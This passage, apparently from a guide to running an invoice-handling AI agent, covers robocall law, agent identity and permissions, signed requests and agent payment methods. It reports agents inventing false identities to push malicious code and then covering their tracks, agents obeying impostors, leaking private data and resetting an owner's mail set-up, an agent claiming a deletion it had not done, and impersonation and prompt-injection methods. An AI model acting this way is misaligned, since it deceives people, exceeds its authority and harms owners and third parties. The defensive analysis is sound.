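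### Calls with an artificial voice

In the United States, rules written for robocalls apply to an agent that makes phone calls. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) rules that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The ruling followed robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

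A caller using an AI-generated voice needs the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing. These rules apply even if a live person controls the voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The message must also identify whoever is responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*.

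A draft order that the FCC circulated for its September 2026 meeting defines a robocall as any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice, so even one call from the invoice agent about a missing order number would count. The consent rule for robocalls covers home lines, mobile numbers and certain other lines, so a call to a supplier's ordinary office line may fall outside it. But many small suppliers do business on a mobile, and the agent often can't tell from the digits whether a number is a mobile. AgentPhone, which promises developers "no compliance headaches", can't supply the consent of the people its customers call, so the partner should record that consent herself, next to each contact's number.

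People can also withdraw consent. National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) explains an order of 30 September that takes effect on 25 November. If someone opts out after an informational call, such as a payment reminder, the caller may apply the request to that category alone. An opt-out from a marketing call ends all marketing calls from that business. Callers may also specify how people must opt out if they say so clearly each time. The firm therefore needs a block list that the phone tool checks before it dials, rather than a note in the agent's memory.

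Rules on disclosing that a caller is an AI are less settled in the United States. The Verge's *The FCC proposes requiring robocallers to disclose when they're using AI* describes an August 2024 proposal that would require disclosure on every AI-generated call. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists a bill, H.R. 1027, that would require similar disclosure on robocalls that imitate a human.

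The advocacy group Club for Growth has asked the FCC to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without prior consent, including calls with AI voices. The National Consumer Law Center objects because it expects more unwanted calls and imitations of recognisable voices (Rouzer, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, 2026). The FCC was still considering the request on 7 October (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

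Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn at the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Constantin notes that the rule also applies to providers outside the union and carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule also protects people who aren't the agent's customers, such as someone who answers its call at a restaurant.

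But a duty to disclose an AI voice doesn't clearly cover every arrangement. Constantin cites a Reuters finding that Meta was testing the use of human contractors to place Muse's calls. The restaurant would then hear a real person, although an AI might have decided what to ask for.

The invoice agent can satisfy both kinds of rule with one opening sentence that says it is an AI and names the firm. The harness should play that sentence as a recording before the model says anything, so that neither a persona file nor a hostile instruction can remove it. The partner should also not give the agent a copy of her voice. Suppliers would get used to taking instructions from a synthetic version of her voice, which would make a forger's imitation more convincing.

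### Agents that made up people

In July 2026, AI agents invented identities in addition to those people had given them. *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a routine test of hacking ability in which the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

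In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

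No agent escaped from its sandbox. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and an error in some prompts made the task seem impossible by the intended route. But agents also misbehaved in other runs, where they had the instructions they needed. The institute can't yet say how far they understood that they were dealing with real people.

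Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI's agents created fake online profiles to target real people*, Anthropic said the prompts had set no specific limits on internet use and the set-up didn't represent any of its production models. OpenAI likewise said the tests didn't reflect ordinary use, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

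The two developers' models differed considerably. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%), while Mythos 5's came from nine of its 43 (21%). These percentages overstate the independent evidence because some runs influenced others. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Outside experts disagree about how serious this behaviour is. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that people had asked a system to hack and it had hacked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo Research, is more concerned because similar behaviour has appeared in several companies' models. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to expect an agent that handles invoices to create fake suppliers. Hobbhahn's concern still applies to any agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task and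 can open accounts to do so.

The design firm already limits the agent's ability to open accounts, because its proxy allows only four destinations and most sign-up pages aren't among them. If the firm later gives the agent a web browser, the mailbox and phone number will be enough to open accounts on many websites. The partner should then require her approval for each new account and keep her own list of them, because she can't close accounts she doesn't know about.

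## Whose instructions the agent follows, and how others verify it

When the design firm's partner writes "send me the client list" to the invoice agent, the harness puts her sentence into the model's prompt as text. It does the same if a stranger writes that sentence, and the name in front may be the only difference between the two messages.

A prompt has separate slots, called roles, for the standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies, and developers train models to give the standing instructions priority. But the format normally has only one role for users. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that software therefore merges several people's messages into that role and marks each with a label such as "userA:". Because the label is ordinary text, a stranger can impersonate another user by copying their display name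 or by typing a line that looks like a label inside his own message, and the model can't look up who sent it.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bau Lab, tested what people can get agents like these to do. It covers Ash, Doug and Mira, and three more agents called Flux, Jarvis and Quinn. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine with a 20 GB persistent volume. It had a Proton Mail account, joined group chats on Discord, and could run any command on its machine, in some cases as administrator. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

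For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Two people, Chris and Andy, owned most of the agents, so almost no one else had authority over them.

The agents still did most of what non-owners asked, unless a request looked openly harmful. Doug and Mira listed folders, transferred files and ran other commands for a researcher who didn't own them. Doug refused to arrange a meeting between another researcher and Andy, but gave away Andy's private e-mail address in the process.

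Ash gave away much more to a researcher who complained about a lost e-mail. The researcher said he was short of time and asked for a table of all recent messages so that he could filter it himself. Ash sent him 124 records with the sender, subject and internal number of each e-mail, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine e-mails.

Whether an agent complied with a request could depend more on the wording than on the effect. The researchers gave the agent Jarvis a fictional owner and put the owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in his e-mail. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number, but when the same person asked for the whole e-mail, Jarvis sent it with the number still in it.

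In another case, Ash damaged the set-up of its owner, Chris, while trying to satisfy a stranger's request. A researcher told Ash a made-up password, got it to agree to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the e-mail that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset its entire mail set-up. It asked her, instead of Chris, to confirm the reset, and then carried it out. Ash couldn't access its mailbox again until Chris reinstalled the software by hand. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the e-mail was still on Proton's server.

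Impersonating the owner gave an attacker nearly complete control of Ash. A researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the owner's name, and repeated requests that Ash had already refused. This failed in the same channel because Ash compared the account's permanent user number with the owner's. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. Ash followed his orders to delete the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings, change its own name and give him administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same trick to have Ash e-mail its contacts a false accusation against an invented person.

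One attack gave Ash outside rules to follow. A researcher persuaded it to write a "constitution" for its chat server with him. Ash's memory file stored a link to the document, which he could still edit. He added "holidays" with special rules, including one when Ash was supposed to try to make other agents shut down. Ash refused about half the time, and he reworded the rules after each refusal until it complied. It also removed people from the server because he had put them on a list of banned members, and it shared the link with other agents without being asked. Reviewing changes to the memory file wouldn't have exposed the new rules, because the file contained only the link, which never changed.

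Non-owners could also use up the owner's resources. At one researcher's request, Ash and Flux answered each other's messages for about an hour. A request to monitor a file left two scripts running on Ash's machine with nothing to stop them. Ten e-mails with attachments of about 10 MB each disabled a mail server. The attachments totaled about 100 MB, or 0.5% of a 20 GB volume, so the cause was probably a smaller limit in the mail software rather than a full disk.

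Some attacks used no false identity. Ash had named six researchers in a public post, and one of them complained and then rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash deleted names from its memory, showed him the changes and agreed to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished replying, but each time it replied to the next person who wrote. A single message from Chris ended the episode, and Ash stayed on the server.

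The model provider can also overrule an owner. Quinn's answers broke off with an "unknown error" when a researcher asked about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai or about research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Moonshot's service. The owner had set no rule against these topics, and the error message didn't show that one existed.

### What the agents refused

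The agents also resisted several attacks. One researcher tried to make an agent spread hostile instructions to other agents, hiding them in encoded text, an image and fake configuration commands. The agent refused every time, even when the researcher tried more than 14 variations of tags that claimed special authority. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an e-mail, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed a bank account number, refused to alter that number in the stored mail.

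These requests resemble well-known attacks, which developers probably cover in safety training. Many of the requests that worked looked like ordinary office business, such as asking for a list of e-mails. This puts the invoice agent at risk, because it handles only ordinary office business.

A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the request was part of a pattern of probing, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no entry about this in Mira's memory files, so the new policy may not have outlasted the conversation.

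### What the study leaves open, and later counts

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen, which takes only one example. They didn't measure how often failures happen or record every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. For instance, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark for similar agents, makes the same distinction between finding types of failure and measuring their rates.

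The set-up was also unusually permissive. The researchers say they didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which is that its agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to channels such as Discord. The impersonation could not have happened as it did if strangers had been shut out of Discord. But a business mailbox has to accept mail from strangers, so the e-mail cases are more relevant to the invoice agent.

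Agents that ran on Kimi K2.5 appear in nine of the ten cases that describe a failure, and agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 appear in two. Claude isn't necessarily safer by that margin, because four of the six agents used Kimi and the researchers didn't try the same attacks on both models. Both models have since been superseded.

The closest thing to a follow-up comes from Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) ran a September version of OpenClaw in a simulated world of businesses and people. Some tasks contained a trap, such as an outsider on an e-mail thread asking the agent to write to a moving company. OpenClaw did something the user hadn't agreed to in 46 of 174 trap runs (26%). Claude Opus 5.5, given Fo's tools and a one-sentence instruction, did so in 43 of 174 (25%),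 so a newer model hasn't removed the problem. Fo did so in 10 of 172 (6%).

Wajo built both the test and the product that performed best, and OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo. The researchers leave testing with outsiders who try harder to mislead the agent for later work, so these rates are of little use for judging the risk of impersonation. They are a rough estimate of how often an agent oversteps when nobody is attacking it very hard.

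Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 models protected information from unauthorized people while still helping authorized ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protection but only 60.4 for help. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for protection and 84.1 for help. Its protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so testing only these models' first answers would underestimate a persistent stranger's chance of getting the information. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance, with 98.1 for protection and 92.9 for help. All of these models had an easier task than Ash, because the software told them each person's true role.

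### Tying authority to an account

Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of such agents rather than a bug, because the model receives instructions and other material as a single stream of text. Better training can make a model harder to fool, but it can't establish who is writing, so something outside the model has to do that.

Ash was right to check the user number, because it stays the same when someone changes their Discord display name. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number into the agent's instructions. It would be safer still if the harness compared the sender's number with the owner's before calling the model, because no message can affect that comparison. The owner's number should also be kept in settings that the agent can't edit, because an impostor who could make Ash rewrite its own files could have made it replace a number stored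 there.

E-mail is harder to verify. The sender chooses what appears in the "From" line. The firm's mail server can check a digital signature that the sender's mail system adds, which shows that a message came through, say, the paper supplier's system. But the signature doesn't show who wrote the message, so a forger who has broken into the supplier's mailbox will pass the check. Caller ID is weaker evidence, since callers can often fake it.

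Even a correct label doesn't make a model reliably reject false claims, and the label's effect is hard for an owner to predict. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models claims they couldn't check, such as that someone had approved an expense. When a claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase for true claims was similar, so the label made the model more likely to act but no better at spotting a false claim. In a separate test that verified only the source's identity, the label made no difference to two models, and a third stopped acting on the claims altogether, true or false.

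### Permissions that software enforces

Once the harness knows who sent a message, it can give each sender separate rights. The invoice agent might use a table like this:

| Verified sender | What the agent may do at once | What the partner has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, from her registered account | Search all mail, write to clients and suppliers, prepare payments | New bank details for a supplier |
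| Colleague, from a company account | Give the status of a bill, file a new bill, draft an e-mail | Sending client data outside the firm |
| Known client | Send copies of that client's own invoices | Discounts and later due dates |
| Known supplier | File a bill, give the status of that supplier's bills | New bank details, new credit terms |
| Anyone else | Acknowledge the message and pass it to the partner | Everything else |

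Nobody can change the table by sending a message, including the partner. She has to log in to the harness's settings.

The harness applies these rules, so the model doesn't have to. When the model requests a tool call, the harness looks up the sender, the tool and the details of the call, and runs it only if the table allows that combination. The details matter because reading mail can be harmless or can leak information, depending on whose mail it is. A supplier's message should let the agent read that supplier's correspondence and nothing more. Under this table, the researcher who got 124 records from Ash would have received an acknowledgement instead.

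Zhu and colleagues tested a gate of this kind, which let an action through only with valid proof of approval. When the proof was invalid, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The gate blocked every request, as it was bound to, because its code rejects invalid proofs. But the high request rates show how little the firm could rely on those two models to refuse.

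A gate on tool calls doesn't stop the agent from putting a secret into a reply it is allowed to send. *Harness-MU* (2026), a harness for agents with several users, also searches each outgoing answer for protected text and, if it finds any, sends a standard refusal instead. A filter like that could have caught the Social Security number in Jarvis's e-mail, however the stranger worded his request. The filter looks for exact text, so a number written out in words would probably get past it.

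Giving people separate rights is difficult when one run contains text from several of them. If the partner asks the agent to pay the month's bills, the run has her rights, but the agent also reads suppliers' e-mails, which may contain instructions. The harness could limit each run to the rights of the least trusted person whose text it includes. That would be safe, but the agent could no longer pay anything. Fo partly applies this rule. Once an outsider joins an e-mail thread, the assistant can't reach the user's task list or reminders from that thread, and Olieslagers and colleagues found that it couldn't record a vendor's reply in either.

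The partner's request can authorise the invoice agent's payments as long as the bank details come from records that only she can edit. A supplier's e-mail could still get a bill paid early, but it couldn't redirect the money.

Heartbeats raise a different problem because they have no sender. If the agent reads 20 waiting e-mails in one overnight run, the harness can't determine whose rights to apply. It should start a separate run for each e-mail, with the rights of whoever sent it. The earlier count of 108 runs a day is already based on one run per e-mail.

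### Confirming through a second channel

Some requests are too risky to accept even from a verified account, because someone may have stolen it. The usual answer is to confirm them by another route, but this can fail if an impostor controls that route too. A researcher e-mailed the agents Doug and Mira, claimed to be Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and e-mail accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But they checked by asking Andy's Discord account, and an impostor in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same account.

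The partner therefore has to choose the second channel in advance, and it has to be one that someone who stole the first wouldn't also control. If an e-mail that appears to be from the partner gives new bank details for a supplier, the harness could send a confirmation request to an app on her phone. It should never use a number or link from the e-mail. Doug rejected the researcher's offer to prove his identity because the researcher was proposing the methods himself.

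Doug's reasoning was sound, but it would also have shut out an owner who had really lost her accounts. The firm needs a way back in that doesn't depend on persuading the agent, such as a recovery code in the office safe that opens the harness's settings.

For the riskiest changes, the firm can require more than one person. Zhu and colleagues measure the protection this gives with what they call the authority cut,

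κ(x) = the smallest |Q|,

where Q is any group of people whose joint approval permits action x, and |Q| is the number of people in it. If the partner alone can approve new bank details, κ is 1, and a thief needs one account. If the rule requires any two of three named people, κ is 2. Exceptions can undo this. A rule that accepts either two colleagues or the partner alone has a κ of 1, because the smallest group counts.

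The measure assumes that each person's credentials are independent. If two of the three people can reset their passwords through the same mailbox, a thief who controls that mailbox can get all the approvals needed. A valid approval also doesn't make a claim true. In a test with Llama, Zhu and colleagues found that a false claim with valid signatures from compromised signers could pass the gate. A forger who convinces two honest colleagues that the paper supplier has changed banks would also get a false claim approved, so one of them should still phone the supplier to check.

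### When someone takes over an agent's identity

The paper supplier has the reverse problem of deciding whether the sender of an order is the design firm's agent, as it claims to be.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, each agent identified itself with a token, a secret string that gave whoever had it full use of the account. The cloud-security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found a database key in the code the website sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read which records, but Moltbook's database had none. Anyone could read the tokens of about 1.5 million agents and then take over any account with a single request.

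The database also exposed 35,000 e-mail addresses and private messages from 4,060 conversations between agents. Some of the messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the leak put accounts outside Moltbook at risk. Outsiders could change records too, as Wiz showed by editing a live post. An attacker could have put hostile instructions into posts that thousands of agents read.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was in place at 01:00, a little over three hours later. The first repair, at 23:29, protected the tokens but left the posts open to editing for another 75 minutes.

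An attacker who steals an agent's token can use its reputation as well as its account. After Bau Lab's agent Ash posted on Moltbook about the secret password, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. If an impostor had written the post with Ash's token, other agents would still have blamed Ash, and nothing in Ash's memory would have explained why.

Even a legitimate account was little evidence of who or what controlled it. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents for each owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that weak checks combined with poorly secured keys make large-scale impersonation possible.

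### How signed requests work

A digital signature lets an agent prove its identity without sending a secret. For an order to the paper supplier, it would work like this:

1. The firm creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in its `gatekeeper` proxy and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The agent prepares an order. The proxy combines the order's contents, the supplier's web address, the time and a random number into a message m, and calculates a signature s = Sign(private key, m).
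3. The supplier's website receives the order with s, fetches the public key and calculates Verify(public key, m, s). The answer is "valid" only if someone with the private key signed exactly this message.
4. The website rejects the order if the time is too old or it has already seen the random number. Otherwise a thief could copy a genuine order and send it again.

An internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures, published in 2024, already defines how to attach such signatures to web requests.

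With this method, a website needs to store only public keys. If Moltbook had used it, people who could read the database would have found nothing that let them pose as an agent. People who could change the database might still have posed as an agent by replacing its public key with their own. Websites therefore have to protect public keys from alteration, but they don't have to keep them secret.

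A valid signature on the paper order shows only that the request came through the firm's proxy. If a forger tricks the agent into ordering 500 boxes the partner didn't want, the proxy will sign that order too.

### Identifiers, registries and NIST's work

To know whom to phone about 500 boxes, the supplier needs an identifier linked to a responsible person or firm, which a key alone doesn't provide. Shapira and colleagues review earlier proposals, including identifiers that others can trace to a human (Shavit and colleagues) and shared technical infrastructure that ties actions to identities (Chan and colleagues).

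A useful record would contain the agent's public key, the name of the firm responsible for it, a contact address, and whether the firm has withdrawn the agent's authority. The supplier could then see that the invoice agent acts for the design firm, and refuse its orders after the partner had shut it down. Such a record would also have helped the buyer who dealt with Muse on Facebook Marketplace.

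Someone has to keep these records. The design firm can cheaply publish its own under its internet address, but a fraudster can do the same under a similar address. A platform could vouch for all the agents it hosts, though that leaves out people who run their own. A central registry would be easier to search and could check who is registering, but it would cost more and be a single point of failure. If it didn't check who was registering, it could end up like Moltbook, with a long list of agents and little information about who runs them.

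In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorization and security among its priorities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre dated 5 February, proposes a project on how to identify and authorize agents. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that the project would trace an agent's action to the agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the authority. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.

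NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, including on how to keep audit records and limit prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, says NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The speaker, one of the draft's authors, plans to explain how they have shaped the centre's demonstration project. Such a project can show companies how to combine the existing standards, but it wouldn't oblige the paper supplier, or anyone else, to use them.

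### The privacy objection

If every agent had to identify itself everywhere, the people who use them would lose much of their privacy. A person can read a medical website or a political newspaper without giving a name. If she sends an agent that signs each request with the same key, every site it visits can recognise it, and the sites can combine their records. If the key leads to a public registry, they can also find out who she is.

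A national registry of agents would itself be worth stealing. The e-mail addresses of people who owned agents on Moltbook were meant to stay private, according to Wiz, but the exposed database held personal information on more than 17,000 of them. A national registry would contain far more names and give a good indication of what each person uses an agent for.

Technical measures can reduce the problem. An agent can use a different identifier on each website, as OpenID Connect already allows for people, so that sites can't easily combine their records about it. This would also make it harder for sites to warn each other about a dishonest agent. An intermediary could confirm that a responsible person exists and disclose the name only under a court order, but users would have to trust the intermediary with the list of names.

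Compulsory identification would also be least effective against the people it is meant to catch. A fraudster can leave an agent's requests unsigned and have it pose as a human visitor, or register it under a false name. Similarly, an agent in the AI Security Institute's tests created false identities to get its code approved. Identification helps mainly when honest agents sign their requests, because websites can then trust those requests more and treat all others with caution.

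This is a good argument for asking an agent for identification only when its action commits its owner or affects someone else. The design firm loses almost nothing by signing its orders, because its name is on them anyway. It has no reason to sign when its agent only looks up the price of paper, and a supplier that publishes its prices has little reason to ask for identification.

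## Payments, bank access and who bears a loss

The paper supplier can check the signature on the invoice agent's order, but it also needs to be paid. The design firm could let the agent pay in at least five ways, and the choice largely determines how much the firm can lose to a forged bill. For each method, the firm needs to know who approves a payment, which limit holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions, and whether anyone can reverse the payment.

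### Five ways for an agent to pay

The crudest method is to give the agent the partner's password for the firm's bank account. The agent can then do anything the partner can, and the bank has no separate record of what it did, as National Law Review (2026) points out in a summary for banks. In effect the agent approves its own payments, and the only outside limits are the account balance and any transfer limits the bank applies.

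A virtual card is a card number with no physical card. The owner can set limits on it and cancel it without affecting her other cards. The invoice agent's card is limited to $300 a payment and $2,000 a month. The issuer checks each payment against those limits, so a hostile e-mail can't get the agent to raise them unless the agent can log in to the issuer's website. Virtual cards are an ordinary product and work at any shop that takes cards online. But neither the shop nor the issuer can tell what the owner asked the agent to buy.

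Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, tries to supply that missing information. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person agreed to. In the first version of the protocol, an order for paper would go roughly like this if the partner is present:

1. She tells the agent what she wants. The agent can record this as an "intent mandate", with conditions and an expiry time.
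2. The supplier's software returns a cart that lists the goods, price and delivery terms. The supplier signs the cart, which commits it to that offer.
3. The agent asks a credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, for a way to pay. The wallet returns a substitute for the card number, so the agent never has the real one.
4. The partner's phone shows her the final cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control. She approves it, and the phone signs it with a private key stored in its hardware. The signed cart is the "cart mandate".
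5. A shorter "payment mandate" goes to the card network and the issuer. It tells them that an agent took part and whether a person was present. The issuer can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the partner for another check.
6. The supplier verifies the signatures, takes the payment and keeps the mandates as evidence in case of a dispute.

If the partner is asleep, she can't sign the cart. She has to sign the intent mandate in advance, for example for up to $250 of paper from one named supplier before Friday. Software outside the model can then allow the purchase only if

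the signature is valid, price ≤ $250, seller = the named supplier, and time < Friday.

A forged bill for $240 from another seller would fail the third test. But Google's first version focused on card payments with the buyer present. It deferred much of the work on unattended purchases, where an always-on agent most needs a signed limit.

Like the firm's signed orders, a mandate can have a valid signature even if someone misled the agent. *Whispers of Wealth*, a 2026 paper, describes attacks on a shopping agent built on AP2 in which hidden instructions changed which products the agent ranked first and extracted a user's data. More than 60 companies backed the protocol when Google announced it, but a company can back a standard without using it. The firm could rely on AP2 only if its suppliers and its card issuer both supported it.

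Visa and Mastercard announced a fourth method in April 2025, a card-network token for agents. The cardholder registers her card with an agent's platform and proves her identity to the issuer. The network creates a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within the limits she has set. Unlike an ordinary virtual card, the token shows the network and the issuer that an agent is paying. In December 2025 Visa reported hundreds of completed purchases by agents, which amounts to a trial, and predicted wide use in 2026. In autumn 2026 National Law Review still treated the networks' standards for agents as something that would shape future rules.

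The fifth method is a wallet of stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Anyone with the wallet's private key can spend from it, so the firm would have to keep the key in its `gatekeeper` proxy. The wallet's balance limits spending, unless its code sets a lower cap. Coinbase's x402 protocol suits payments between programs. A website answers a request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the site then returns the data.

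Few ordinary suppliers are ready to accept stablecoins. On 9 November 2026 the US bank PNC began a pilot that lets some corporate clients receive the stablecoin USDC and automatically converts it to dollars, according to ABC Money's *PNC launches stablecoin payment pilot with Coinbase* (2026). In PNC's research, only 17% of corporate treasurers said they were ready to use stablecoins. The pilot is for recipients of payments and does not involve agents.

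| Method | Who approves a payment | Limit outside the model | Getting the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's bank login | The agent, which the bank takes for the owner | The balance and the bank's transfer limits | Difficult, and rarely possible after a wire |
| Virtual card | The agent, within the owner's settings | The issuer's limits per payment and per month | A card dispute |
| AP2 mandate | The owner, for one cart or in advance | The signed terms, if software checks them | Depends on the payment method underneath |
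| Card-network token | The agent, after the owner registers it | Limits tied to the token | A card dispute |
| Stablecoin wallet | Whoever has the private key | The balance, or a cap in the wallet's code | Normally only if the recipient agrees |

For a firm of six in late 2026, a virtual card is the sensible choice. Most suppliers accept it, its spending limit is enforced outside the model, and the firm can dispute a bad payment.

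### The most the invoice agent can lose

Suppose a forger sends the agent bills for $300 each. The issuer approves six, totaling $1,800, and declines the seventh because it would bring the month's total to $2,100. If the bills are for $240 each, like the one for paper samples, the issuer approves eight, totaling $1,920.

The loss is never more than $2,000 in one calendar month, but fraud doesn't have to stay within a month. If the limit resets on the first, the forger can take $2,000 on 31 October and another $2,000 on 1 November. In general the maximum loss is

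L = $2,000 × k,

where k is the number of calendar months in which the forger can charge the card before someone cancels it. A partner who first reads October's statement on 10 November could find that $4,000 has gone. A limit on any 30 consecutive days would halve the two-day loss, if her issuer offers one. Genuine bills also count toward the limit, so in practice the forger would get less, and the issuer would start to decline the firm's real suppliers. Those declined payments may be the partner's first warning.

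If the agent can log in to a bank account with $40,000 in it, it can lose all of that money, 20 times the card's monthly limit. It may be able to lose more than the balance by borrowing. For example, Citi's user agreement (2026) allows customers to take cash advances from credit cards and borrow on loan accounts online.

These figures don't include the money an agent can lose by charging too little. If the invoice agent gives a client 25% off a $10,000 job, the firm loses $2,500, more than it could lose through the card in a month, and no payment system is involved.

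### Agents that ran a shop

When Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let an agent run a business with real money, the main problem was underpricing. In *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model that the researchers called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and acted as its wholesaler.

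The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave other items away. It also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were about 99% of its customers. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

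The second round, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had customer records, a better browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare.

The researchers also added a second agent as chief executive, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The second agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributed more of the improvement to the procedures and better tools than to the chief executive. That is plausible, because the second agent seems to have had the same tendency to please as the first.

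Claudius also made legal mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters used forged company documents to overrule the agent acting as chief executive. The shop gave away its stock, including a games console, and lost hundreds of dollars.

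Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which had a budget of $100,000 and hired human staff. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 6,000 napkins. Some weeks after the café opened, the Associated Press reported that less than $5,000 was left of a budget of about $21,000. Much of the money spent had gone on setting up the café, so the remaining balance is weak evidence about whether Mona could ever make a profit.

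These are demonstrations rather than controlled experiments. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures between rounds, so it is unclear exactly how much each change contributed. Customers in both offices also enjoyed tricking the agent, and most of a design firm's clients have less time for that. Still, the improvements suggest a simple safeguard for the invoice agent. The software can show it the cost of a job and reject any lower quote.

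### The banks restrict outside agents

In October 2026, several large US banks began to close off the first of the five payment methods. Their measures differ more than the headlines suggested:

| Institution | Blocks outside agents? | Shifts the risk to customers? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes, if they use a customer's login | Yes, in terms that take effect on 1 January 2027 | Read-only data through approved connectors |
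| Citi | Yes, according to its public statement | Yes, in terms updated in November | Limited read-only data through certain connectors |
| Bank of America | Restricts them | Still working out who is liable | A person has to approve money that leaves the account |
| Charles Schwab | Yes | None announced | A read-only connection is in development |
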